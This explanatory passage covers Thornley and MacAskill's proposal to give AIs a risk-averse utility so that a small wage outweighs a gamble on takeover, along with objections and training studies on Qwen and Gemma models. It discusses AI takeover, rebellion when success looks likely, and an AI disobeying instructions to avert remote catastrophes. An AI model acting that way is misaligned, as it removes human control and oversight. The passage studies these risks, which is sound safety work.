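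A misaligned AI may have little to lose by rebelling, so one proposal is to pay AIs to cooperate. But if a risk-neutral AI thinks that a takeover has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it, they would have to promise it 98% of the universe.

Now give the AI the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is its wealth in dollars and α is 0.01. Its utility can't exceed 1, so an even chance of taking over everything is worth at most 0.5. A promise of x dollars, with a 51% chance of payment, is worth 0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, which Thornley and MacAskill convert to a wage of about ten cents a day. Much stronger aversion would backfire. With α = 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

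The utility function makes the AI cautious about what it owns, not about what its designer wants. Its purpose is to restrain an AI that may not care about her wishes at all. If Rob had this utility and earned the same wage whatever he did, he would have no preference among Sure, Coin, Unclear and Mirror. If Alice paid him a dollar per point, he would value Coin and Unclear at $4.88 each and take either over Sure. He would be almost risk-neutral about her reward and would treat ignorance exactly like chance. Thornley and MacAskill compare such AIs to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but whose bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's.

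Applying the same function to Alice's reward would be a serious mistake, because the function exaggerates losses. With α = 0.01, a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units outweighs a near-certain gain of any size. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI whose only goal was human welfare might therefore disobey instructions, or do something worse, to prevent a remote catastrophe. They advise against combining CARA with that goal and prefer AIs whose goals include following instructions and respecting rules.

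### Objections to the proposal

The deal works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. An AI certain of receiving $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it were more than 99.97% confident of success. A sufficiently powerful AI might be that confident, and Thornley and MacAskill do not claim to have a solution for such an AI. They hope that weaker AIs, while they can still be paid to cooperate, will help align the stronger ones.

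Critics have also argued that catching a risk-neutral AI could be more useful. It might attempt a takeover that is likely to fail, and a failed attempt would alarm people more than a confession made in exchange for payment. The reply is that a risk-neutral AI won't attempt a takeover without some real chance of success, whereas a risk-averse AI could reveal its goals by how it spends a small payment. This assumes the AI will accept the payment, but a very cautious AI might avoid any deal that exposes it.

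Another objection is that payment can secure only work the employer can check, and alignment research is hard to check. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, debates between AIs, and bonuses paid years later, when people can judge the work. With α = 0.01, these methods need only modest sums, but they work only if the AI believes its employer will still be there to pay.

The largest uncertainty is whether the training would generalise. Developers can safely train a model on small gambles, but they can never stage the choice that matters. Zhang and others (2026), a group that includes Thornley, trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on hypothetical prizes of up to $100 and tested it on astronomical ones. The best methods raised the share of safe choices from about 2% to about 70%, which is still far too low for a safeguard.

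In a later study, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, again including Thornley, tried describing the attitude instead of demonstrating it. They wrote a "constitution" of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put it in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy to respond like the first without it. The training material contained no choices between two options with numerical probabilities, so the test format was new to the model.

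The experiments used two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. When the format of the questions changed, the best Qwen versions trained on a constitution chose the target action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. The 90% and 95% come from the best of twelve constitutions, so a typical one would do worse. Gemma models trained on gambles matched or beat those trained on constitutions, and the larger Gemma model trained on a constitution was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. Training also unintentionally made all four models favor immediate rewards more.

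Ordinary training already produces some risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% when the gamble was worth $10 on average and about 15% when it was worth $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at the lower stakes and gave up about 8% at the higher stakes, while two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

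An agent with α = 0.01 would also give up about 5% of the expected value to avoid an even chance of $20 or nothing, so at that scale it would look much like Gemini or Claude. But it would value an even chance of $20 million or nothing at only $69.
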